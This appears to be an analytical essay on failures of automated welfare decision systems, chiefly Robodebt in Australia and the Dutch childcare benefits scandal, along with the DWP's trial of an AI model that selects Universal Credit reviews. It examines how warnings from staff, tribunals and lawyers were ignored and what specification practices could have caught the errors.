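Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026). The DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

Evidence to Parliament confirms only part of this. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and for the results by protected characteristic, a legal category that includes race and disability. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), which contains the written answer, lists Targeted Case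 Reviews among the department's controls and describes them as checks on claims at risk of being incorrect, but does not mention a model that selects claims for those reviews. The answer and the test can both be accurate, because a review is not a fraud investigation and the word "directly" does not rule out a review leading to one.

The number of reviews has grown quickly since they began in 2022. Some of the reviewers work for TP, a contractor formerly called Teleperformance. By March 2025, reviewers had completed 1,149,940 reviews, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). They found 243,600 incorrect claims, or 21%, including some in which the claimant was underpaid. They found nothing wrong in the other reviews, which numbered more than 900,000.

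*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that the share of incorrect claims fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024-25, which was lower than the DWP had expected. Better selection could help claimants as well as the Treasury, since fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. To show that the model selects claims better, the DWP would need to compare it with other ways of choosing them. Its early reviews allowed such a comparison, because it tested them first on randomly selected claims and then on claims chosen by risk rules (DWP, 2022).

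What happens to claimants after selection is only partly known. According to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the DWP has said that it recovers overpayments found in a review and seeks a penalty or prosecution where appropriate. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, a 2026 article by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, is the first empirical study of the reviews. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through one and concludes that there are significant questions about whether the process can remain fair. The sample is too small to show how often reviews go wrong, and the study covers the reviews, not the new model.

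In a 2022 debate in Britain's House of Commons, the MP Kate Osamor described 29 constituents whose Universal Credit had stopped while the Risk Review Team, a separate unit of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), handled their cases. Stevens's *Risky business* reports that some had waited as long as 11 months with little explanation. A manager at the charity Turn2us, quoted in Big Issue, welcomed a DWP decision to stop automatic suspensions and urged the department to make the change permanent. If payments continue during a review, claimants whose awards are correct will still lose time to it, but they will keep their income.

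An earlier DWP model, which flags requests for Universal Credit advances (loans to people waiting for their first payment), gives some idea of how staff act on a score. Over three years, officials reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk, saving less than £5 million, or under £720 per request, according to a letter from the DWP to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. To estimate p for that model, we would also need to know how many flagged requests officials approved, and u depends on how many rejections they later reversed.

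For the new model, L will depend on what reviewers do when a claimant cannot produce a document. If they adjust only the part of the award that the document supports, a claimant missing an invoice for £50 of childcare could lose about £50. If they stop the whole award, the claimant could also lose the month's rent and food money.

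## Warnings from staff, tribunals and claimants that did not change the system

Developers who miss something before launch can still learn about it from frontline staff who apply the rules, claimants who complain, and tribunals and courts that compare decisions with the law. Under Robodebt, all of these except the courts had reported problems with income averaging by mid-2017, but the government kept using it until November 2019. The developers worked in the Department of Human Services, so some of these reports could have reached them without leaving the department.

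### What frontline staff reported

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the new process could not find all the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her director and assistant director. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Royal Commission's report traces these warnings. Taylor had noticed a false domain assumption. The specification relied on claimants to correct a wrong average, but the process was not collecting the facts they would need.

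On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, emailed staff to say that nothing had changed in how they assessed income or calculated debts. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor replied that Campbell was "being misled". The Royal Commission found that Campbell's statement was false and that she did not engage with Taylor's concerns or those of another whistleblower. Taylor retired in mid-2017.

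Other bad news never reached the secretary in writing. In 2015 the department tested the process on 2,600 people, and far fewer of them responded than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, but according to an email that November, the general manager had decided not to send it to her. The Royal Commission thought either that Campbell had heard the results in person and preferred not to have them on paper, or that her officials were afraid to deliver them.

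The Community and Public Sector Union, the main public-sector union, wrote to ministers and executives from early 2017 and got little meaningful response. *Opinion piece by Melissa Donnelly, National Secretary Community and Public Sector Union* quotes a Centrelink worker who said "we all tried to tell them".

It is hard to know how many staff objected at the time. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions in which frontline workers said they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. The submissions are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails, because the Royal Commission published them more than three years after a court had declared Amato's averaged debt invalid, and nobody could question the writers. The Royal Commission did not assume the staff it heard from were typical.

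Staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Some employees felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches, including failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny (The New Daily, 2024). In July 2026 another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the government, alleging that it had mistreated her after she objected to averaging (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

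### What complaints did change

In late 2016 and early 2017, so many claimants complained that the department struggled to handle the complaints. In response to some of these complaints, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, made the online system easier to use and brought staff back into part of the process. But when the head of ACOSS raised both practical faults and the deeper problems of averaging and the reversed burden of proof, Tudge acted on only some of the practical faults. The Royal Commission accepted that he felt bound by the Cabinet's decision to run the scheme, but he could still have investigated the deeper problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

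The government also gave people a reason not to complain publicly by releasing information to the media about recipients who had criticised the scheme. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of the minister's power. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. The department investigated whether staff had followed procedure in one of these cases, but it did not review how it calculated debts.

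### Tribunal rulings that each settled one debt

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard social security cases in two stages. In the first stage, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Justice Kyrou, 2024), the hearing was private, only the claimant attended, and the tribunal did not publish its decision. Either side could then ask for a second review.

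On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member who later wrote articles about Robodebt, ruled that an average was not enough evidence for a debt and that the department's use of it was unlawful. The ruling cancelled the debt in that case, but other claimants and their lawyers could not look it up and cite it.

The department received the tribunal's decision, but Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She sent the department's chief counsel a list of tribunal cases, which by 18 May included this one, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. Bundy agreed in her testimony that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. The chief counsel admitted that she had failed to set up any system for tracking legal problems that the tribunal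 identified.

The department did not appeal, so it lost only one debt and kept using the method. An appeal could have taken the question to a court, whose decision would have applied to everyone. Carney says the government "gamed" merits review to avoid accountability. Bundy's testimony also points to neglect, since an official who has not read a ruling can hardly plan around it.

The tribunal's members also disagreed with one another. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that numerous first-stage rulings struck down averaging. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 114 other decisions members accepted averaging without considering what the Act required. An official who wanted to believe the scheme was lawful could find support in those decisions. Publishing the decisions would have exposed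 the conflict and let members see one another's reasoning.

Carney published his argument as an article in April 2018. A policy official in the Department of Social Services, who already had doubts, read it and pressed for outside legal advice. The department obtained that advice in August, then left it in draft.

Madeleine Masterton's challenge, the first to reach the Federal Court, met a similar obstacle to the tribunal cases. She sued on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. The Royal Commission concluded that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. The judge who approved the 2021 class action settlement said that much of the hardship was avoidable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes him as saying that the government should have heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed them to a court.

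### Why the Ombudsman did not settle the legal question

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme instead of one person's debt. In early 2017 the office began investigating the scheme, including whether it followed the law. The Department of Social Services had a 2014 opinion from its own lawyers that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Its officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the opinion.

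The same department then asked one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 opinion for a new one. The lawyer advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. An acting secretary in the Department of Human Services had asked for legal advice on averaging on 6 January. The Commission found that Campbell stopped that work because she feared it would reveal to the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful.

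On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked in writing for the legal basis of averaging. Officials drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, decided to withhold the 2014 one. The plan failed because the other department had already given the Ombudsman a 2015 ministerial brief that mentioned a need to change the law. When the office asked about the brief, the Department of Social Services sent both opinions on 1 March. It falsely claimed that the scheme's designers had since adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns.

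The Ombudsman therefore had the crucial document before finishing the report. The office circulated a draft on 10 March, two days after Carney's ruling. The secretary of the Department of Social Services replied in a letter that the scheme operated in line with the law, though he had not checked this. The Ombudsman gave this assurance substantial weight and printed the letter as an appendix. Deception explains much of this outcome, but the office also had two conflicting legal opinions and relied on a department under investigation to say which was right.

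The published report did not answer the objections to averaging or the burden of proof, but both departments cited it to defend the scheme. Officials told the next minister for human services that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately. This made later warnings easier to dismiss, even though the investigation had left the legal question open.

The Ombudsman's office returned to the question of legality in a follow-up report, and the February 2019 draft had a section on it. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell, wrote to the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later the government's own lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

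In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported that two of the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was Wilson, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent MP Kate Chaney. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that public servants have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman's office log its communications with agencies. A log would make this kind of pressure easier to trace, but it would not give the Ombudsman a legal opinion independent of the agency.

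### Dutch courts that confirmed the harsh rule

The rulings of the highest Dutch administrative court shaped how officials handled later cases, unlike those of the Australian tribunal. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) uses legislation, parliamentary records and earlier legal research to show why this made matters worse for parents in the childcare benefits scandal.

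Some lower courts read the law less strictly than the tax authority did, but the highest court, a division of the Council of State, consistently overruled them. Its rulings confirmed that the authority had to reclaim everything, so officials had no reason to reconsider. In October 2019 the court reversed its position. It held that the law let the authority choose how much to reclaim, and that the consequences for a family must not be out of proportion to the purpose. The court's president later conceded that judges had gone along with the failure for too long. Other parents never reached a judge, because the tax authority took years to process their objections.

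Parliament had several chances to step in. The Council of State, which also advises on bills, said of the original legislation that a hardship clause was crucial to prevent "grave injustices". The government left out the clause, which would have let officials soften a decision in an unusually harsh case. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system, both chambers unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law within six months. The junior finance minister had warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, but most MPs wanted even stricter ones.

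The National Ombudsman reported on the harm to claimants in 2013, 2015 and 2017. For a long time, only a few MPs took significant action. Ministers made scrutiny harder by refusing requests for information that they said contained "personal opinions on policy", and by giving Parliament incomplete information about the use of second nationality.

Bouwmeester warns about hindsight and does not claim to explain fully why these controls failed. Legal scholars still disagree about how much of the harshness came from the statute. Judges could apparently have reduced it earlier, since in the 2019 rulings they reached the milder result by reinterpreting the existing law.

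### How appeal counts mislead

An agency that ignores individual rulings may still track how many appeals it loses. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions and 3,000 are wrong. Only 60 of the wronged people (2%) appeal, and 80% of them win. The agency sees 48 reversals, or 0.48% of its decisions, although 30% were wrong.

If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wronged people who appeal, and w the share of their appeals that succeed, then

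reversals as a share of all decisions = e × a × w

which here is 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0048. The agency knows the result but usually not a, because it cannot count wronged people who stay silent. Under Robodebt, a was likely to be low, given the misdirected letters and missing payslips.

The opposite mistake is to treat the success rate of appeals as the error rate for all decisions. Suppose 14 people with correct decisions also appeal, and all lose. The agency now has 74 appeals and 48 reversals, a success rate of 65%. The table shows two very different systems that could produce these figures.

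| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wronged people who appeal | 60 (2%) | 60 (20%) |
| Other people who appeal | 14 | 14 |
| Successful appeals | 48 | 48 |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 65% | 65% |
| True error rate | 30% | 3% |

Staff could tell the systems apart by rechecking 200 randomly chosen decisions. They would expect to find about 60 errors in A and 6 in B, if they checked against the law rather than the agency's own business rules.

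Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported that of 2,699 appeals against Centrelink debts, the tribunal set aside 960 decisions and varied 132, about 40% in total. People who appeal are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that 40% of all Centrelink debts were wrong. The figures also include debts unrelated to averaging, and the tribunal could set aside a correctly calculated debt if repaying it would cause serious hardship.

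In early 2017 the department said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. The department denied this, and it had a point, since a letter asking about a discrepancy is not yet a debt. But the 80% did not show that the debts were correct, because averaging had produced most of them, so neither figure measured how many people had received a false debt.

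### What a working channel needs

A warning needs a named recipient with the power to suspend the rule, who should also work outside the unit that has to meet the savings target. Taylor tried four places in the compliance system before she wrote to the secretary, and none of them took responsibility for deciding whether the process worked. The Royal Commission's recommendation 13.1 calls for genuine consultation with frontline workers when Services Australia designs and introduces a programme, and 13.2 calls for managers to have a process for reviewing and responding to those workers' feedback. Neither recommendation specifies who must decide or by when.

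The recommendations on tribunal rulings are more specific. Recommendation 20.1 would have Services Australia identify first-stage cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials in both departments. Recommendation 20.3 would have the Department of Social Services bring every significant decision to its secretary. Recommendation 20.2 covers training for the lawyers who advise on these rulings, and 20.4 calls for publishing first-stage social security decisions that reach important legal conclusions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

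Whoever receives a warning must also have a duty to answer it, with reasons that someone else can check. When Leon read about another of Carney's rulings in 2018, she asked her chief counsel, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel said no, because the department had used the information it had at the time. Leon asked again whether the scheme was lawful, and the chief counsel assured her that it was. The Royal Commission found no reasonable basis for that confidence. To tell Leon that the scheme was unlawful, the chief counsel would have had to admit her own earlier failures. A lawyer with no part in the scheme should have answered instead, in writing and by a deadline. In 2021 Services Australia likewise asked about the change from "must" to "may" and got a reply that left the legal effect unresolved.

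Finally, the agency needs a rule for when one ruling triggers a review of all similar cases. Carney also examines this step in his test of the reformed system. The Royal Commission's recommendations bring a ruling to senior officials' attention but don't specify what they must do next. A stronger rule would apply whenever a tribunal rejects a decision for a reason that covers every case decided by the same method. The agency would then have to either appeal, or stop using the method and reopen the other cases. Under that rule, the agency would have faced this choice on 8 March 2017, 32 months before the government gave up averaging.

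One tribunal member can be wrong, and the 114 decisions that accepted averaging show that members may disagree. The option to appeal protects a lawful programme from a mistaken ruling. The rule would have done little for Dutch parents before October 2019, because the highest court kept siding with the tax authority. The rule would also need to cover cases that an agency recalculates or settles after someone challenges the method, as happened with Masterton's debt. Otherwise the agency could avoid a wider review by giving way to each person who sues.

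## Whether ignorance explains failures in which someone knew

The warnings described above are the main reason to doubt that developers' ignorance caused these failures. In the worst cases the facts were available, and people with power did not want them. If so, teaching developers more about benefit law would have changed little.

*Ignoring harm, saving face* (Hannah and Botterill, 2025) examines the evidence given to the Royal Commission on Robodebt. It finds that many officials knew the scheme was unlawful and inaccurate, or had direct evidence of it, while senior executives went to great lengths to avoid acknowledging this or writing it down. The paper calls this avoidance strategic ignorance. Someone who avoids one legal opinion can avoid the next, so providing more information does not solve the problem.

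### The legal advice that never reached Cabinet

The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services had to decide whether it complied with social security law. In a 2014 opinion, Social Services' lawyers doubted that the plan was lawful. That plan already gave people a chance to respond before the government raised a debt, so it was the same in substance as the scheme that later ran.

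The warning reached Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, in a brief that Human Services sent him on 12 February 2015. According to the Royal Commission, Human Services recognised in the brief that averaging would need a change in the law and would probably misstate people's fortnightly income. Morrison approved further work on the plan eight days later.

The proposal sent to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March did not mention averaging or the legal problem. It said officials would assess income and calculate overpayments as before, and an attached checklist said the plan needed no new law.

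The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs what happened in between. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, gave her department's "bottom line" to Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme at Human Services. Wilson said the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging. He then removed averaging from the draft proposal and added the statement that nothing would change.

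Anyone who compared the proposal with its costings could have seen that averaging was still part of the plan. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but the proposal promised about 867,000 reviews over three years. Nobody had budgeted for the extra staff, so the savings depended on averaging the income of people who did not reply.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) concluded that by 25 March the two officials Withnell had misled knew the plan involved averaging and had come to believe the law allowed it, so it is hard to say how much difference his lie made.

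### Advice that officials avoided or left unfinished

When the scheme came under public attack in January 2017, lawyers at Human Services drafted an advice that defended averaging only tentatively and recommended consulting lawyers outside the department. A later version sounded more certain and omitted that recommendation. On 21 January Golightly wrote that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by seeking outside advice. Two days later the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, emailed another deputy secretary to recommend a legal review of the whole process, but Golightly in effect turned the idea down.

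The outside advice that Social Services left in draft in August 2018 went against averaging, 13 months before the Solicitor-General's opinion ended the practice.

In 2017, the Ombudsman's lawyers also wrote a draft appendix to that year's report that accurately described how the averaging worked and concluded that no statute authorised it. The published report omitted the appendix, and the NACC found no explanation for this. Wilson's attempt to mislead the office therefore cannot fully explain why the published report left the legal question open.

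IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal Robodebt's lack of a legal foundation. In the same passage, Holmes criticised the rush to implement the scheme and how little interest anyone took in whether it was legal.

### Two inquiries and six people

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, but reversed that decision after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy commissioner then heard evidence in private from all six people and 33 other witnesses.

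| Person and role | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew the Cabinet proposal left out averaging and the legal problem, and did nothing to correct it | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled Social Services. May not have meant to mislead Cabinet |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: withheld the 2014 advice from a first reply and approved false statements in a second |
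| Catherine Halbert, senior executive, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt: did not know the statements were false |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | Not corrupt: believed what her specialist lawyers told her |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet; stopped work on legal advice; told consultants not to deliver a critical report | Not corrupt: the evidence did not establish that she acted dishonestly |
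| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | Not corrupt: relied on the departments' assurance that the plan needed no new law |

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings, because a criminal court could not hear the admissions they made to the NACC.

The two inquiries read largely the same documents but disagreed about what four people had been thinking. They also disagreed about whether Campbell ordered work on legal advice to stop in January 2017. The NACC found no direct evidence that she did and thought Golightly's reluctance was the more likely cause. Golightly had died before either inquiry began, so she never gave her account, and former colleagues had an obvious reason to blame her.

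Someone cleared of corruption may still have known the facts. Campbell knew what the February 2015 brief said about legislation, and Morrison had signed the brief. The NACC had to decide whether they acted dishonestly, which is a narrower question than whether they should have noticed that the warning was missing six weeks later. The NACC agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

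### Systems that did what their owners asked

In Michigan, the vendor answered criticism by saying that MiDAS worked as the state intended. The vendor had an interest in saying so because accused claimants were suing it. But the claim fits the court record, which shows that staff followed the same decision trees when they handled cases by hand.

The vendor's defence only shifts the question to the people who approved the specification. Officials within "the state" also disagreed, since the head of the agency's policy unit had advised against the decision trees.

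The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who took a similar view of Robodebt. He thought the technology had worked very effectively and "was asked to do something daft".

Paul Henman's 2025 article *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots* argues that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure". Carney cites it for the idea of an "overly responsive" public service culture, in which officials are too eager to deliver what ministers seem to want. Henman took that phrase from a report that Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, wrote for the Royal Commission.

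An argument from that culture to that conclusion needs four premises. The first is that the software applied the rule officials gave it, which is largely true, apart from some bugs. The second is that the rule was unlawful whether staff or software applied it. The 2015 pilot is good evidence for this, because staff averaged incomes by hand while programmers were still building the online system. The third is that senior officials had reason to doubt the rule was legal, and the 2014 advice and the February brief gave some of them that reason. The fourth is that they went ahead to please ministers rather than because they misunderstood the law.

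The evidence for this last premise is mixed. Golightly told Wilson that Morrison wanted a version that needed no legislation. Morrison denied saying this, and none of the officials who testified to the NACC had heard him say it. The NACC thought the idea more likely came from a general belief among senior officials that a plan had less chance of going ahead if it had to pass the Senate. Officials who guess what a minister wants and then supply it are being overly responsive. But the same evidence shows that several officials had also convinced themselves of a mistaken view of the law.

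Even if all four premises were true, the technology would still have mattered. An unlawful rule that staff applied to a few thousand people by hand would have done far less damage than one meant for hundreds of thousands. The Royal Commission, as IDM quotes it, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Henman's conclusion explains why the government adopted the rule more convincingly than it explains why the rule hurt so many people.

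### A lawyer's memo in the Netherlands

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the Dutch tax authority's benefits office, wrote an internal memo about the parents who had used the Eindhoven childminding agency. She concluded that the office had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

Palmen's memo is strong evidence that someone qualified to judge had told the office it was in the wrong. However, the memo concerned only one group of families, the Eindhoven parents. Acting on it would have helped them years earlier but would not by itself have ended the all-or-nothing rule, because the highest administrative court went on requiring full repayment until October 2019.

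### What the builders and reviewers did not know

According to the University of Adelaide article, Peter Whiteford, whose analysis of claimants' incomes undermined the averaging rule, wrote in 2021 that Robodebt was "intentional, and not the result of mistakes in design or implementation". Later evidence makes this hard to accept as it stands.

The NACC found "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed Robodebt. Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, who developed the plan, did not properly understand the Act's fortnightly income rule, and neither did Withnell or Golightly. They sometimes worked from the Social Security Guide, but more often from their impression of what the department had always done.

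Britton and Ryman knew that compliance officers had occasionally averaged someone's income as a last resort, after a full investigation had found no better evidence. Under the new scheme, the department would also have no better evidence if a person failed to reply. The two men concluded that the situations were the same in principle and that no new law was needed. They overlooked that the officers in the older cases had looked for evidence first. Both inquiries accepted that the men believed their argument.

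So the people closest to the specification did have a gap in their knowledge of the law, though they knew that another department had raised an objection. They needed a lawyer to explain why the objection was right, but the branch did not properly involve its own department's legal division in developing the plan.

Haste made this worse. Withnell testified that this measure was far more complex than 11 or 12 earlier budget measures combined, and that his division was still delivering half a dozen of those. Witnesses described Golightly as a bully and said few subordinates dared bring her bad news. The proposal was one of 51 in a single portfolio's budget submission. The committee of ministers worked mainly from Department of Finance summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals.

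Division of labour also left later reviewers with a false history. Halbert took over responsibility for the scheme at Social Services three weeks before Christmas 2016. When the Ombudsman asked how the department had satisfied itself about the law, she and her staff had to work out the answer from old emails, because none of them had been involved in 2015. Halbert supplied the false claim that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The NACC was not persuaded that she knew it was false, but found that Wilson knew when she approved the reply.

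Musolino's case is less clear. In June 2018 she recommended inviting the Ombudsman to examine the scheme again, partly to confirm that it was operating legally. The NACC found it hard to believe that someone who thought the scheme unlawful would have done that. But her confidence rested partly on the Ombudsman's 2017 report, which had relied on an unchecked assurance from Social Services.

The unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments are the best evidence that this kind of failure can happen without a cover-up. The policy team and the lawyers each knew half of the problem, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman made no finding of concealment. Services Australia had asked about the new wording, whereas Golightly had a chance to ask a legal question in 2017 and chose not to. The department looks less innocent after September 2023, when it learned of the risk but let the cancellations continue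 for another ten months.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by state of knowledge: nobody on the project knew, another team knew, someone with authority set a warning aside, or a true assumption later became false. Several cases moved from one state to another over time.

| Case | State of knowledge | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| French benefits simulator | Nobody on the project seems to have noticed the overseas exception | A closer reading of the law |
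| Income apportionment, Australia | Nobody is known to have challenged it before 2020; lawyers then disagreed about the old rule | A court ruling |
| Winter payments, New Zealand | Nobody noticed the gap in the Act; staff later questioned the suspensions and were told the system was right | Checking the bill against its purpose, then taking staff seriously |
| Automatic cancellations, Australia | The old rule became wrong when the law changed; separate teams each knew part of the problem | Reading the amendment and the business rules together |
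| Grant checks, South Africa | Researchers and officials knew the databases were out of date; the meaning of income is still before the courts | Current data, and a final ruling |
| MiDAS, Michigan | The policy head's warning did not stop the decision trees; other staff knew that letters were coming back | Someone able to refuse the specification |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Managers set a legal memo aside; ministers and MPs had earlier warnings | A duty to act on the memo, and courts willing to limit recoveries |
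| Robodebt | The designers misunderstood the law; senior officials set warnings aside or hid them | Disclosure of the 2014 advice, and someone able to refuse |

The Universal Credit rules on early claims and National Insurance numbers are missing because no inquiry has established who knew about them.

Counting the rows would not show how common each state is, because the sworn inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch scandal were more likely to find an ignored memo than the Ombudsman's investigation of the job seekers' cancellations was. A royal commission on the cancellations might find a warning that the Ombudsman missed, or confirm that there was none.

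Better information would have helped most clearly in the French, New Zealand and job seekers' cases, where no one with authority is known to have wanted the error. Apportionment is a partial exception because lawyers could not agree on the right calculation, but officials could still have done better with the information they had. The NACC cites a Services Australia sample in which 714 calculations had relied on apportionment. In 457 of them (64%), the file already held enough evidence for a properly informed calculation.

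In Michigan, better training for the programmers might not have been enough, because the agency had already heard an objection from its own policy head. For Robodebt, the missing step was disclosure to Cabinet. The NACC judged that if officials had sought competent independent legal advice before the plan went to Cabinet, the government would very probably not have approved it without new legislation. But a law permitting averaging would have made the debts lawful without making the calculations accurate, so Cabinet would also have needed the brief's other warning, that averaging would probably misstate people's real income.

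A warning helps less when the people who receive it want the policy anyway. In 2013 most Dutch MPs wanted stricter rules despite the junior minister's warning, so parents depended on someone else with the power to say no. The highest administrative court did so six years later.

A power to refuse can also fail. Social Services had this power in February 2015, and Wilson used it when she told Golightly that the calculation could not change without legislation. By Wilson's account, she then accepted Golightly's spoken assurance that the scheme would not use averaging, and her department did not check whether the costings still depended on averaging.

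## Specification practices and which failures they would have caught

In March 2015, anyone at the Department of Social Services who compared Robodebt's costings with the proposal for Cabinet could have seen that the plan still relied on averaging. Some specification practices make such comparisons routine, so that catching an error does not depend on one official thinking to look. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended several of these practices. Nobody has rerun these projects with the practices in place, so any claim about what they would have caught is a judgement based on the record of each case.

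### Linking every coded rule to the statute

An analyst lists every rule in the software, cites the section of law behind it and copies out the section's words. A lawyer who did not write the rule then records whether it matches those words. The copying matters because officials often work from a guide or from habit instead of the law itself, as Robodebt's designers did.

Finding the right words in an Act can take several steps. The Act sets the rate of Youth Allowance, a payment for young students and job seekers, through a series of numbered points. As the Federal Court of Australia (2025) explains, point A1 of section 1067G sends the official to H1 to work out the income reduction, and H1 requires the official to apply H23 where appropriate. H23 contains the fortnightly rule, quoted here from the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026).

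| Coded rule | Section relied on | What the section requires | Mismatch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the pay in the tax record by the days the employer listed, multiply by 14, and use the result as income in every benefit fortnight | *Social Security Act 1991*, section 1067G, point H23 | Income counts "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received" | The rule moves pay into fortnights when the person may have earned nothing. Each fortnight's figure is right only if pay was steady, and the rule does not check for that |

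Scott Britton and Jason Ryman could have filled in this row in 2014, while they were developing the plan. But they believed averaging was lawful as a last resort, so they might have written "existing practice" in the last column. Having a lawyer fill it in would have been safer but could still have failed, since one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice against averaging later approved it as a last resort. LSJ reports no evidence that Human Services received the 2014 advice at the time, so both departments would have had to work from the same table.

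For the Targeted Compliance Framework, the table would have linked automatic cancellation to the word "must" in section 42AF(2). When the draft bill arrived in April 2021, an analyst could have looked up every row that cited an amended section and found the conflict a year before the law took effect. This works only if the agency repeats the check for every amendment, which is a lot of work for an Act on its 152nd compilation. DEWR's staff might also have skipped the check, because they thought the bill would not change their processes.

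### Testing assumptions on old files

Victoria Legal Aid's submissions for Deanna Amato show what a list of Robodebt's assumptions might have looked like. According to her lawyers, the government assumed that her average fortnightly income matched what she had earned in each fortnight, and inferred from this that she had misreported her income, received benefits she was not entitled to, and owed the difference. If that assumption is false, the three inferences are unsupported, so the developers could have tested it first.

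Staff could have tested averaging on the files that compliance officers had reviewed by hand before 2015, some of which held employers' pay records. They could have taken 50 files with those records, averaged the yearly total in each, and compared the result with the actual fortnightly pay. Peter Whiteford later found that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income, which would be two or three people in 50. Steady earners were probably even rarer in the reviewed files, because officials had picked those files for large discrepancies.

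In Amato's case, the Federal Court found no evidence ("no probative material", in the order quoted by The Canberra Times) that she had earned her income evenly.

Under Recommendation 15.5, Services Australia and Social Services should document the basis for the assumptions behind compliance measures in the budget, including data sources. Under 15.6, they must give this documentation to the Department of Finance so that it can test the figures. Both recommendations concern what a plan will cost and save, and a costing counts a false debt as a saving. Finance officials could therefore have confirmed Robodebt's expected savings without asking whether people owed the money. They would have been more likely to question the number of people expected to reply, which the government also overestimated.

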